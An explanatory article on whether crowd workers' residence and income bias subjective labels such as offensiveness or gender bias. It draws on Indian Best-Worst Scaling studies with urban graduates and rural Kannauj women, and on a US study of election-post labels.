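# Whether crowd workers' backgrounds bias subjective labels: urban, rural and low-income annotators

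## How crowd workers produce labels and how group differences are measured

Crowdsourced annotation means paying many people, hired through an online platform, to label data. Companies and researchers use the labels to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An annotator is anyone who assigns labels, and a crowd worker is an annotator hired task by task. Each item they label may be a sentence, a post, an image or a recording. Some questions about items have a right answer. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of whether an image contains a human face, and contrasts it with whether a piece of text is offensive. "Offensive" is a subjective label, meaning that informed, careful people can disagree about it without any of them being mistaken.

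A subjective label may therefore depend on who gives it. Where annotators live and how much they earn could both influence their labels, since urban and rural people, or richer and poorer people, often differ in schooling, everyday language and life experience.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005, was for years the best-known marketplace for this work. Clients posted small tasks, and approved workers took them on. Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up. Amazon closed the marketplace on 30 September 2026, but much of the research on annotators uses labels from it or from rivals such as Prolific.

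### From task to dataset

A research team might want to know whether each of 600 sentences is offensive to women. One invented example is "He let his wife handle the money, and look what happened." The team writes a question, a list of permitted answers and instructions, then uploads them with the sentences to a labelling service. AWS's *Enhanced data labeling*, the documentation for Amazon's Ground Truth service, describes a job of this size. Each item goes to three workers, the default for classifying text, so the 600 items become 1,800 tasks, which the service sends to workers in batches.

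Each worker's answer is an individual label, and the service merges these into one. If two workers answer "not offensive" and one answers "offensive", a majority vote gives the sentence the single label "not offensive" in the finished dataset. Ground Truth's default for text instead estimates each worker's accuracy from the pattern of answers and weights the workers accordingly. A worker who regularly disagrees with the others because of a different outlook will therefore tend to be rated inaccurate. The dissenting answer stays in a folder of raw responses, but later users of the dataset see it only if the team publishes it.

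The merged labels can also affect items that nobody has read. On jobs of at least 1,250 items, the client can turn on automated labelling, in which a model learns from the human labels and then labels the items it can classify with enough confidence. AWS sets the threshold for text at 95 per cent accuracy and counts a label as accurate if it matches what its human workers would have given, so any slant in the workers' answers becomes part of the standard for the automated labels.

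The team can follow this procedure without knowing who the workers are. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes platforms whose design treats workers as interchangeable, and clients who choose workers by quality scores without considering what they know or have experienced.

### What "bias" is measured against

Calling the label on the invented sentence biased requires saying what an unbiased label would have been. For the face in the image, the unbiased label is the correct answer, and a group of annotators is biased if its mistakes tend in one direction. "Offensive" has no correct answer to compare with, and people who call such labels biased usually mean one of two other things.

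Calling labels biased may mean that they differ from the views of the whole population. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's people live in rural areas, and 60 per cent of rural people but only 30 per cent of urban people find a sentence offensive. Across the country, 42 per cent find it offensive. If only one annotator in ten is rural, we would expect 33 per cent of annotators to find it offensive. The gap comes from the mix of annotators, not from bias in any individual. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, tried to avoid this problem by recruiting annotators who matched the United States population on sex, age and race. Matching on those three traits does not guarantee a match on residence or income.

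The other comparison is with the people affected by the item or by a model trained on it. Denton and colleagues advise dataset builders to ask which communities a model will affect most, and which would be harmed most if the annotators included none of their members. Some evidence suggests that closeness to a problem changes how people judge it. Díaz and colleagues cite survey findings that, among people who have experienced abuse online, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. They also cite work by Patton and colleagues on Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where annotators with ties to the community labeled the posts significantly differently from trained social-work graduate students.

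The two comparisons can conflict. Even in a perfectly representative sample, other annotators may outvote the people a remark is aimed at, and a panel made up only of those people will not represent the population. Researchers cannot choose between the two on statistical grounds, because the choice depends on what the dataset is for.

### Descriptive and prescriptive guidelines

How to interpret a difference between groups depends largely on the instructions annotators receive. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds. Descriptive guidelines invite annotators to give their own views, so the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard and ask annotators to apply it whether or not they agree with it. A social media company that needs a model to enforce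 its content rules would use prescriptive guidelines.

Their experiment shows how much the wording matters. They took 200 Twitter posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and gave them to 60 British workers on Mechanical Turk, randomly divided into three groups of 20. The first group answered a descriptive question, whether they personally felt the post was hateful, and were asked to ignore what other people might think. The second group decided whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and were asked to set their personal feelings aside. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition. On average, two annotators in the descriptive group gave the same label 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent in the group with detailed guidelines and 72.5 per cent in the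 control group.

The control group disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that annotators given a brief definition rely largely on their own opinions. A dataset with a paragraph of instructions may therefore be mostly descriptive in practice, even if it looks prescriptive.

Suppose rural annotators call more sentences offensive than urban annotators do. Under descriptive guidelines, this difference may be a fact about the two groups that the dataset was meant to record, and training annotators until they agree would destroy that information. Under prescriptive guidelines, everyone was supposed to apply the same rule, so the difference is a fault and removing it is good practice. Either some annotators did not follow the guidelines, or the guidelines were incomplete and annotators used their own judgement where no rule applied. High agreement under prescriptive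 guidelines also does not show that annotators accept the standard, which is set by whoever wrote the rules. Röttger and colleagues warn that the rules can leave out minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing them.

The distinction is even less clear in real tasks. Denton and colleagues cite research in which workers assumed that the client knew best and tried to answer as the client would. A worker who does this on a descriptive question reports a guess about the client's opinion rather than their own.

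### Three explanations of an urban-rural gap

Even when the guidelines plainly ask for personal opinions, a gap between urban and rural labels has at least three possible sources.

The gap may be a viewpoint difference, which remains even when everyone has understood the task and the item. Suppose women keep the accounts in most of the households that the rural annotators know. These annotators read the sentence about the wife and the money as an insult to competent people, while the urban annotators read it as a joke about one unlucky husband. Both groups can explain the sentence correctly in their own words, and each group gives the same answer as before when asked again a month later.

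A gap between groups may be measurement error, caused by the task itself through unclear wording, poor translation, a confusing interface or haste. Suppose a translator renders "offensive" with a word that village speakers use only for swearing. When asked about a sentence with no swear word, rural annotators answer "no". Once the team corrects the translation, they answer much as the urban annotators do. Measurement error can just as easily hide a gap.

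Selection may also distort the comparison, because a platform can attract unusual members of a group. For example, the only villagers who sign up might be young graduates who have returned from the city and own a laptop. They might understand the task, give honest opinions, and produce labels that closely match the urban ones. A researcher would still be wrong to conclude from this that village and city people agree, because most of the village never took part.

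Crowd workers are self-selected, and the work draws people for whom being able to work at home matters. Kauffman, who took it up in 2015 after a serious illness, writes that it was marketed to single parents, carers and people with disabilities. Pawloski (2026), in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, recalls starting during maternity leave. More than 60 per cent of crowd workers in the United States are women, while in most of the world the majority are men. Díaz and colleagues report that in the Global South the online crowd over-represents educated young men from the upper tiers of local society. Rural and low-income annotators on platforms in the Global South may therefore be far from typical of rural and low-income people there.

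The explanations can of course operate together, and a single gap may contain some of each.

### Agreement and what it leaves open

The usual check on label quality is agreement, the extent to which annotators give the same label to the same item. Raw percentages flatter it, because people who answer at random will sometimes match, and will match often if one answer is much more common than the other. Statistics such as kappa correct for this. With Pₒ for the agreement observed and Pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

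κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose annotators choose "not offensive" 80 per cent of the time and "offensive" 20 per cent. Two people answering blindly at those rates would both choose "not offensive" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose "offensive" 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68 per cent agreement by luck. If the observed figure is 74 per cent, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. That is close to what happened in the hate speech experiment, where the descriptive group's 73.9 per cent corresponded to a kappa of 0.20. The control group scored 0.15 and the group with detailed guidelines 0.78.

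Agreement of 0.20 does not necessarily mean the work was poor. Pei and Jurgens point out that using agreement to measure quality assumes that the task has one true answer and that disagreements are mistakes. When they had 262 people rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also handles rating scales, was only 0.29. Yet the comments' average ratings correlated at 0.67 with scores from an earlier dataset that had used different annotators and a different method. Averaging nearly nine ratings per comment had cancelled much of the individual scatter.

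Low agreement on its own cannot distinguish a difference of viewpoint from error. Consider a large pool of annotators, half of them rural, and three ways in which they might label the same items:

- Every rural annotator sincerely finds every item offensive and no urban annotator does.
- Everyone is confused and in effect tosses a coin.
- The rural half consistently misreads the question and answers "offensive" throughout, while the urban half answers "not offensive".

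In all three cases (random answering, sincere disagreement and consistent misreading), two annotators drawn at random match about half the time, and kappa is about zero. Asking people to label the items again would identify those who answered at random, because their answers would change. It would not separate sincere disagreement from consistent misreading, since both produce stable answers. Telling those two apart requires finding out what the annotators thought the question meant.

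Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed one of the few datasets that allow part of this check. Four annotators had judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, and had written down their reasons. Two months later they reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose were whose. The odds of an error, defined as departing from the consensus, were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on others. When error was instead defined as rejecting one's own earlier answer, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators were thus more likely to disagree with the consensus on these items, but also more likely to stand by their answers. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, and four annotators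 are very few. Still, scoring annotators by agreement would have counted all those departures from the consensus as failures.

The share of disagreement that is plain error will vary from task to task. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, a 2025 paper on choosing which items to label, stresses that error and genuine variation can occur together, and that imprecise measurement is one cause of error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers. The analysis found disagreement on more than 30 per cent of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

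### The basic statistical model

To measure a group difference, researchers usually treat each label as a sum of parts. In words, a label equals the overall average, plus an adjustment for the item, plus the annotator's baseline, plus the group effect, plus noise. In symbols, for annotator i and item j,

yᵢⱼ = μ + bⱼ + aᵢ + γGᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average label and bⱼ is how far item j lies above or below it. The annotator baseline aᵢ, modeled as a random intercept, is one person's general tendency to label strictly or leniently compared with others in the same group. Gᵢ is 1 for a rural annotator and 0 for an urban one, so γ is the rural-urban difference. The last term, eᵢⱼ, is the variation the other terms don't explain. For example, the average on a 1-to-5 offensiveness scale might be 2.3. If the sentence about the wife is more offensive than average (+0.8), and the annotator is lenient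 (−0.5) and rural (+0.3), with a little noise (+0.1), the rating is 3.0. For yes-or-no labels, a similar sum determines the probability of a "yes".

Items need their own term because annotators rarely all see the same ones. If rural annotators happened to receive nastier posts, their higher ratings would look like strictness. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found an accidental imbalance of this kind in a hate speech dataset. Posts full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters had gone disproportionately to Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful, and the model learned to associate religion with that style of writing.

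A statistical model of the labels needs a term for each annotator because labels from the same person are not independent evidence. If two rural and two urban annotators each label 1,000 sentences, they produce 4,000 labels, but the rural-urban comparison still rests on four people. If one of the rural annotators labels strictly, a model without annotator baselines will treat that person's 1,000 labels as independent evidence and estimate a rural effect with high statistical confidence.

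Leaving annotator baselines out of a model can change a study's conclusions. Pei and Jurgens included a term for items but none for annotators, and found several significant differences by race, age and gender in the offensiveness ratings. Maurer and colleagues refitted that model with and without annotator baselines. Adding the baselines hardly changed the estimates. For instance, the estimated difference between Black and Asian annotators went from 0.183 to 0.187 points on the five-point scale. But the standard error of that estimate, which measures its uncertainty, rose from 0.045 to 0.160, and none of the previously significant group effects remained significant.

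That jump is about as large as one would expect. When each person gives m labels, and a share ρ of the variation left after allowing for items is due to differences between people, leaving out the baselines makes the standard error of a group difference too small by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The 262 annotators rated about 50 comments each, so a ρ of about one quarter is enough to produce the three-and-a-half-fold increase. Divided among many categories, 262 people were too few to tell whether the groups differed.

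The model also assumes that a group is stricter or more lenient by the same amount on every item. If rural annotators were harsher about swearing but more lenient about jokes at a wife's expense, the differences could cancel out and give a γ of zero. Chew and colleagues therefore add a term for each annotator's personal view of each item. In their illustration, one annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, and both stand by their answers. Such views differ from repeated errors, as when an annotator who thinks sarcasm offensive keeps failing to notice it, and from a single slip caused by tiredness. With one label per person per item, however, a personal view can't be distinguished from a momentary slip without repeated labelling or follow-up questions.

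The coefficient on "rural", γ, also does not show why a gap exists. It would include the effects of a sincere difference of opinion, a mistranslated question or an unusual set of recruits without distinguishing between them.

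## Office staff and rural women rating gender bias in India

Two linked studies from India come close to comparing urban and rural annotators. In 2023, 20 graduates at a research institute ranked English sentences by how gender-biased they were, and the two halves of their answers produced similar rankings. In 2024, 15 low-income women in a rural district did a similar task in Hindi, and their answers were close to random. Evidence from the second study suggests this was because most of the women could not follow the task, rather than because rural women see gender bias differently or have no settled view of it.

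### How Best-Worst Scaling works

Both studies used a method called Best-Worst Scaling, showing each annotator four sentences at once and asking them to pick the most and the least gender-biased.

Those two picks determine the order of five of the six possible pairs in a set of four sentences. If an annotator picks A as the most biased of sentences A, B, C and D, and D as the least, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C rank above D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. Comparing every pair among 1,000 sentences would take 499,500 judgments, whereas researchers using Best-Worst Scaling typically collect judgments on 1,500 to 2,000 sets of four.

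Each sentence has to appear in several sets, with different companions each time. With twice as many sets as sentences, each sentence appears in eight. Its score is then

score = (times picked as most biased − times picked as least biased) / times shown

Suppose one person answers each of the eight sets, and the sentence is picked as most biased five times, as least biased once and not at all twice. Its score is 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and halving the result converts them to a scale from 0 to 1, so the sentence's final score is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. If three people answer every set, the same calculation uses 24 judgments instead of eight.

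The method is appealing because people find it hard to use a rating scale consistently. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, and collected the same number of answers with each method. Workers who rated the same term again on a nine-point scale, minutes or days later, gave it a different rating 37 per cent of the time.

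The researchers compared Best-Worst Scaling with the rating scale using split-half reliability. They divided the answers at random into two halves, calculated a full set of scores from each half, and correlated the two sets. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. A value of 1 means the two halves rank the items identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Best-Worst Scaling reached 0.98 and the rating scale 0.95. The gap was wider with fewer answers, and wider still for awkward phrases. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", Best-Worst Scaling reached 0.79 and the rating scale 0.17.

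All of those workers were native English speakers in the United States, and they judged single words or short phrases. Kiritchenko and Mohammad noted that an annotator has to consider four items at once, but they did not measure the mental effort this takes. Annotators have to keep much more in mind when the four items are full sentences.

Best-Worst Scaling also can't show whether one group is stricter overall than another. Each answer adds one point to one sentence and takes one away from another, so if all sentences appear equally often, the average score is zero (0.5 after rescaling) whoever the annotators are. A person who finds nearly every sentence biased can make exactly the same picks as a person who finds almost none biased. Removing these individual baselines is often useful, but it also means that if rural women thought every sentence far more biased than urban women did, the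 scores would show only differences in how the two groups ordered the sentences.

### The English ratings

*Fifty Shades of Bias* (Hada, Seth and colleagues, 2023) aimed to measure degrees of gender bias, because most earlier datasets only sorted sentences into categories. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, write 1,000 English sentences by completing or rewriting short "seed" sentences with a bias against one gender. Given the seed "The country discovered new land", for instance, the model added brave men who claimed the land for their king.

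The researchers thought a large crowdsourced study might be ideal for such a subjective question because it would bring in more perspectives, but they worried about quality control. Instead, they recruited 12 men and 8 women within Microsoft Research India by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in others they know. All came from India, had native proficiency in English and at least an undergraduate degree, and already had some basic understanding of gender bias. The researchers briefed each of them personally.

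The written instructions mixed the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. They encouraged raters to go by instinct, but also defined gender bias as systematic unequal treatment based on gender and gave examples of negatively and positively biased statements. They warned that some questions had preset answers and that too many mistakes on these could lead to rejection. This shared guidance may explain some of the consistency in the results.

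The 20 raters gave 5,285 answers to 2,000 sets, two or three per set, and the split-half reliability was 0.86. A sentence about a man's skilled hands shaping a clay vase scored 0.08, close to the bottom, while one declaring men the superior gender scored 1.

A split-half reliability of 0.86 means that another batch of answers from similar people would probably produce much the same ranking, but not that people elsewhere would agree with it. Colleagues who recruit one another are likely to have similar outlooks, which raises reliability. A mixed panel whose members all understood the task but disagreed would have scored lower. Hada and colleagues described the scores as what most of their annotators thought, said they were not the only correct ones, and named recruitment from a single country as a possible source of bias.

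### The Hindi task in Kannauj

A year later, all four of those researchers joined a larger team that used the method in Kannauj, a district in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. For *Akal Badi ya Bias* (Hada, Diddee and colleagues, 2024), the team worked with Karya, an Indian organisation that pays low-income people to do data work on a smartphone app. Karya had a $2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, which also funded the study. Karya's *Collecting and annotating a corpora of 500,000 text sentences* (2023) describes the grant's purpose as finding out whether small digital jobs for women can help identify and reduce gender bias in AI.

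Hada and colleagues considered the 2023 raters an urban group and now wanted the opinions of rural women. They hoped the sentences these women picked out would represent the stereotypes and exclusion that Hindi-speaking women face more widely.

Fifteen women took part, all native or fluent speakers of Hindi. A third had not passed the tenth grade, and about 30 per cent had a high school diploma or a bachelor's degree. Two thirds lived in households earning less than 12,000 rupees (about $144) a month. Nearly all belonged to marginalised castes, and most were married. Most had no steady income and, when they did work, usually worked on farms or in other people's homes.

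The team had GPT-3.5-Turbo generate 2,000 new English sentences. Machine translation into Hindi failed their quality checks, so people translated the sentences. The women then attended two hours of training by video, with a walk-through of examples and written Hindi guidelines based on those from 2023. Each woman received 261 sets of four sentences, close to the Microsoft raters' average of 264.

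Agreement between the rural women was 0.08, which Hada and colleagues took as a sign of random answering. Removing answers given in under 30 seconds raised it only to 0.11, so haste was not the main problem. In 30 per cent of answers, the women picked the same sentence as both the most and the least biased of the four.

Someone who makes both picks at random and independently will choose the same sentence twice 25 per cent of the time. The women did so slightly more often. The overall figure does not show that all of them were guessing, because four or five women who picked the same sentence twice every time would produce 30 per cent even if the other ten never did. Hada and colleagues do not report the figure for each woman.

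Sincere disagreement could explain the low agreement, but not why anyone would pick the same sentence as both the most and the least biased of four, since no opinion about gender bias makes both true. A woman who saw no difference between the sentences might tap the same one twice, but she would then have had nothing to judge.

The final scores would have hidden the problem. A double pick adds one point to a sentence and takes one away, so it has the same effect as not picking the sentence at all. Enough double picks pull every score towards the middle of the scale, and someone using the dataset later would see only moderately biased sentences. The confusion is visible only in the individual labels, and only because the app accepted double picks, which the 2023 instructions had forbidden. If the app had blocked them, the annotators would have been just as confused, but their labels would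 not have shown it.

### What the women had trouble with

When the team interviewed the women afterwards, most said they had not understood the training. Some had struggled to connect by video, and others found the language and the explanation of the task confusing. Some also found the formal Hindi in the sentences hard to understand, and some thought the sentences were nonsense.

The women were often right on that last point. Native Hindi speakers reviewed the whole dataset and judged that about 30 per cent of the sentences did not fit the social and cultural setting of rural India. Roughly 11 per cent had no clear meaning in translation, such as "the country discovered new land", which had been one of the seeds in 2023. Another 17 per cent contained words that are uncommon in India, such as "dating" or "cowboy", many of which the translators had spelt out in Hindi script. The remaining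 2 per cent referred to things unfamiliar in India generally, such as Thanksgiving or mowing the lawn.

Best-Worst Scaling makes this kind of fault worse because each question contains four sentences. If 30 per cent of sentences are unsuitable and the sets are random, only 24 per cent of sets (0.7⁴) would contain four suitable sentences. About three sets in four would have included at least one sentence that the women could not be expected to understand, compared with three questions in ten if they had rated sentences one at a time.

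An earlier check, done for another part of the study, had given little sign of this problem. Six of the authors read 1,800 English sentences that the model had generated from the 2023 prompts, and marked about 8 per cent as nonsensical, especially in an Indian context. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the authors judged different sentences by a different standard. Still, graduates who read English easily will have trouble telling which sentences will confuse someone reading them in Hindi in a village.

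The translators had to know which English words were familiar to their particular readers, which careful work alone may not reveal. When the team tried machine translation on other datasets, "teacher" became *adhyapak*, a formal word, although people speaking everyday Hindi just say "teacher". Other English words, like "dating", mean little to many readers.

Hada and colleagues found that Hindi has no word for "bias" in the English sense, and that the words people commonly use mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion. Using any of these would slightly change the question annotators are answering. For example, a woman looking for the most discriminatory sentence might reasonably pass over a stereotype that excludes nobody.

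Neither Hindi nor the four-way comparison is enough to explain the result. In *SemRel2024* (Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues, 2024), native Hindi speakers used Best-Worst Scaling to judge how closely pairs of sentences were related in meaning. With four answers per set, the split-half reliability was 0.93 to 0.94. People can clearly make such comparisons in Hindi, but we should not expect figures that high for the Kannauj task under any conditions, because the *SemRel2024* sentences came mainly from Hindi news and relatedness is less a matter of opinion than gender bias.

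Limited schooling isn't a sufficient explanation either. In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of Hindi-translated Scale for Measuring Maternal Satisfaction*, researchers read translated questions aloud to 25 new mothers in Chhattisgarh and found that illiterate and literate women understood them about equally well. But those questions were about the women's own experience, and the person asking them could hear when a woman misunderstood. The women in Kannauj had a video call, and then had 261 sets of sentences to rate on a phone.

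### The Lucknow workshop

For the 2024 study, Hada and colleagues also held a Hindi-language workshop in Lucknow district, in the same state, to learn what women there understood by gender bias. They did not ask the women to rate anything. Fourteen women aged 18 to 24 took part, most of them studying for bachelor's degrees. The Milaan Foundation, a charity that had worked on women's empowerment for more than 20 years, helped develop the workshop, and most of the women had attended its activities before.

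In one exercise, the women made up backstories for two frogs, one female and one male. They tended to describe the female frog as afraid, weak or unsure, and the male frog as brave or curious. They agreed less about the male frog, and some thought he was stupid or cared only about seeming brave. The exercise revealed stereotypes that a direct question might have missed, since the women had begun the day confident that they understood gender bias.

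They then acted out short scenes. About three quarters of the teams chose to show men and women as equals, and teams that showed traditional roles said this was how their parents or neighbours would behave. The researchers saw this as a loosening of rigid gender norms. The women may also have worked out which answers the facilitators preferred, particularly as discussion had turned to right and wrong ways of speaking about people.

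The women failed to agree on a definition of gender bias, partly because they were tired by then, but they produced more than 80 different sentences illustrating it in their own words.

The workshop is better evidence about viewpoints than the Kannauj task, because the women could explain what they meant and the facilitators could ask questions. It also supports the view that gender bias is a subjective label, since even 14 young women of similar age and education did not agree on what it meant. But it is weak evidence about the women of Kannauj. Most of the Lucknow group were students who had already been exposed to the subject, and no urban group did the same exercises.

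### Comparing the two rating studies

The two rating studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answers.

| | Microsoft Research India, 2023 | Kannauj, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 12 men and 8 women | 15 women |
| Schooling | At least an undergraduate degree | A third had not passed tenth grade |
| Recruitment | Through colleagues, with some knowledge of gender bias | Through a data annotation platform |
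| Preparation | Personal briefing by the researchers | Two hours of training by video |
| Sentences | 1,000, in the original English | 2,000 others, translated into Hindi |
| Answers | 5,285 for 2,000 sets (about 2.6 each) | Up to 3,915 for about 4,000 sets (about 1 each) |
| Consistency | Split-half reliability of 0.86 | Agreement of 0.08, statistic not named |

Any of these differences could have made the answers less consistent, and comparing only one group on each side makes it impossible to separate their effects. Gender is a particular problem because the questions were about gender bias and most of the Microsoft raters were men. Even a clear difference in rankings could have been a difference between men and women.

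We know the Microsoft raters were urban only in where they worked. The 2023 study gives their country, education and gender but not where they grew up, so some could have come from villages much like those in Kannauj.

The two consistency figures are not comparable either. Hada and colleagues call 0.08 "agreement" without saying how they calculated it, and only a split-half correlation could properly be compared with 0.86. If 0.08 is a split-half correlation, the two halves of the data gave almost unrelated rankings. If it is a chance-corrected measure such as kappa, agreement was barely above chance. If it is the share of cases in which two women made the same two picks, random tapping would produce 0.06 to 0.08, depending on whether double picks count. The answers look close to random on all three readings, so the researchers' conclusion holds.

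Ordinary agreement is also a poor measure for this method, as the 2023 study explains. When two sentences are almost equally biased, annotators should split between them, which helps give the sentences similar scores, but a measure of agreement counts the split as a failure.

The small number of answers makes the comparison harder still. Fifteen women with 261 sets each could give at most 3,915 answers. Under the usual design, 2,000 sentences make 4,000 sets, so each set received slightly less than one answer on average. If each woman's sets were drawn independently at random, over a third of the sets would have had no answers, and only about a quarter would have had answers from two or more women. Agreement can be calculated only for sets that two or more women answered, and the study does not report how many there were.

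A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The Spearman-Brown formula relates the reliability of an average, rₙ, to the reliability of a single judgment, r₁, and the number of judgments averaged, n:

rₙ = n r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) r₁)

In 2023 each sentence received about 21 judgments, so each half of the data had 10 or 11, and a split-half reliability of 0.86 corresponds to about 0.37 for a single judgment. In Kannauj each sentence received at most about eight judgments, or four in each half. Annotators exactly as consistent as the Microsoft raters would then have had a split-half reliability of about 0.69. These conversions treat all judgments of a sentence as interchangeable, which is only approximately true when the other sentences shown with it change from set to set. The fairer comparison for Kannauj's 0.08 is about 0.37 if it measures agreement between individual women, or 0.69 if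 it is a split-half figure. It is far below both, so having few answers per set does not fully explain the low result.

Hada and colleagues draw a stronger contrast in their discussion, writing that urban audiences can complete such tasks with "high accuracy" and that low-income or rural crowd workers present an additional challenge. The 2023 study measured reliability, not accuracy, and its authors explicitly denied that their own scores were the only correct ones. Calling one group accurate treats its ranking as the standard for everyone else. The wording also attributes the difficulty to the workers, although the interviews and the review of the sentences show that much of it came from the training and the material.

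Data of this kind can show a distinct rural viewpoint only if rural and urban annotators judge the same sentences, each group's ranking is reasonably stable, and the two rankings differ. The Kannauj answers were not stable. If 0.08 is read as a reliability, the women's ranking could be expected to correlate with the Microsoft ranking at no more than about √(0.08 × 0.86), or 0.26, even if both groups had judged the same sentences and held identical opinions. A low correlation would therefore not have been evidence that the women disagreed with the Microsoft raters, and the data cannot show that they agreed either.

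The Kannauj study shows a problem of access. Researchers gave women with much less schooling a task that had worked with English-speaking graduates. The task was in formal Hindi and followed a video call that most of the women could not follow. The researchers paid the women and collected their answers, but those answers mostly failed to capture what the women thought about gender bias. This measurement error was large enough to hide any viewpoint difference that might exist.

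### Why the researchers still want rural annotators

Hada and colleagues argue that people's sense of gender bias depends on their experience, education and community, so a dataset labelled only by urban graduates will present one group's view as though it were everyone's. They warn that leaving out rural viewpoints can lead to cultural erasure. Rural Indians also increasingly use the technology. The paper cites survey figures in which the share of Indian households with a smartphone rose from 36 per cent in 2018 to 74.8 per cent in 2022. Wider smartphone ownership also makes it practical to offer people paid annotation work on a phone.

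This argument doesn't depend on the Kannauj data. Even if rural and urban women agree about most sentences, nobody can know that without asking them in a form they can answer. The failure in Kannauj arguably strengthens the argument, because a team that set out to include these women, and worked with an organisation experienced in employing people like them, still missed problems that became obvious once the women described them.

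The researchers recommend training annotators more intensively and pre-testing them to make sure they can do the task well. They also recommend that the generated sentences match the social and cultural contexts of the Hindi-speaking community, and that the task have a simpler, more intuitive structure with clearer expectations. They based these recommendations on the interviews and the sentence review, and did not return to Kannauj to test them.

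In Karya's later Project Sanmati, 20,000 women in eight states themselves wrote and evaluated sentences about the gender bias they met in daily life, in Hindi and five other Indian languages. Because they were writing about their own lives, they did not have to interpret unfamiliar references such as cowboys or Thanksgiving. For each language, 10 to 15 women attended workshops to define what bias looks like locally, and their definitions helped to shape the scheme for coding the sentences. Two of the 2024 authors, Safiya Husain and Vivek Seshadri, describe the project with Kavya Tadakaluri in the India AI Impact Summit's *Casebook on AI and Gender Empowerment* (2026).

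The project produced more than 15,000 sentences, which Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) presents as the basis for a future test of gender bias in Indian-language datasets. The coders had to refine their labelling scheme repeatedly before they applied it consistently, and some of the women's sentences were unsuitable for coding. So some of the difficulty in Kannauj may come from the subject itself and persist even with better sentences and training. Sanmati also required each participant to have her own Android phone and an internet connection, which excluded women without them.

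## Rural and urban Americans labelling election posts

The ratings from Kannauj were too unstable to compare with anyone else's. A more direct comparison comes from the United States, where a research team in 2026 published USE24-XD, a dataset of nearly 100,000 posts from X (formerly Twitter) about the 2024 presidential election. Six large language models labelled the posts. To check the models, the team also paid 34 people on Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 of the posts, and asked them where they lived and what they earned.

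### The workers and their task

Eleven of the workers lived in rural areas, 11 in suburbs, seven in urban areas and five in areas they described as metropolitan. Thirteen had household incomes below $40,000 a year, six of them below $20,000. Another 11 had between $40,000 and $75,000, and ten had more. The published breakdown lists each trait separately, so it does not show how many of the poorer workers lived in rural areas.

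Three workers decided whether each post contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. A post could have several labels or none. The workers used the same definitions as the language models, which makes the task closer to prescriptive labelling. But they spent an average of only 28 seconds on each post, and "sensationalism" leaves a lot to the reader's judgment even when it is carefully defined. The team scored the models against the workers' majority vote, so any habit shared by a group of workers could affect which model looked best.

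Some of the first workers answered every question "true" or every question "false". This stopped after the team limited the job to people in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate above 95 per cent and Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification. The stricter rules reduced one source of measurement error but made selection bias a bigger concern. The rural workers in this study had long experience of doing paid online tasks, which most rural Americans don't have. Twenty-four of the 34 workers were men, although most American crowd workers are women.

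### How large the differences were

The team compared groups with a chi-squared test. Chi-squared (χ²) measures how far the actual counts are from those we would expect if every group used a label equally often. It grows with the number of labels, so in a large dataset even a trivial difference can produce a high value. Cramér's V removes the effect of size. For a label that a worker either applies or doesn't, the basic formula is

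V = √(χ² / n)

where n is the number of judgments. V is 0 if all groups use the label at the same rate, and 1 if a worker's group completely determines the answer.

Suppose rural workers call posts sensationalist in 40 per cent of 1,000 judgments, and everyone else does so in 30 per cent of 2,000. Chi-squared is then 30, and V is √(30/3,000), or 0.1. In this example, a V of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of ten percentage points.

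In the election study, V for residence ranged from about 0.08 to 0.15 across the five labels, and all five associations were statistically significant. Rural workers used "sensationalism" relatively often. The strongest association was between political ideology and "speculation" (V = 0.27), a label centrists applied most. The written results also cover party and education, but not income.

The differences between rural and urban workers are small but would matter if they were real, because a gap of 10 or 15 points in how often people apply a label could change the majority vote on quite a few posts. The team concluded that workers' backgrounds had measurably influenced their labels.

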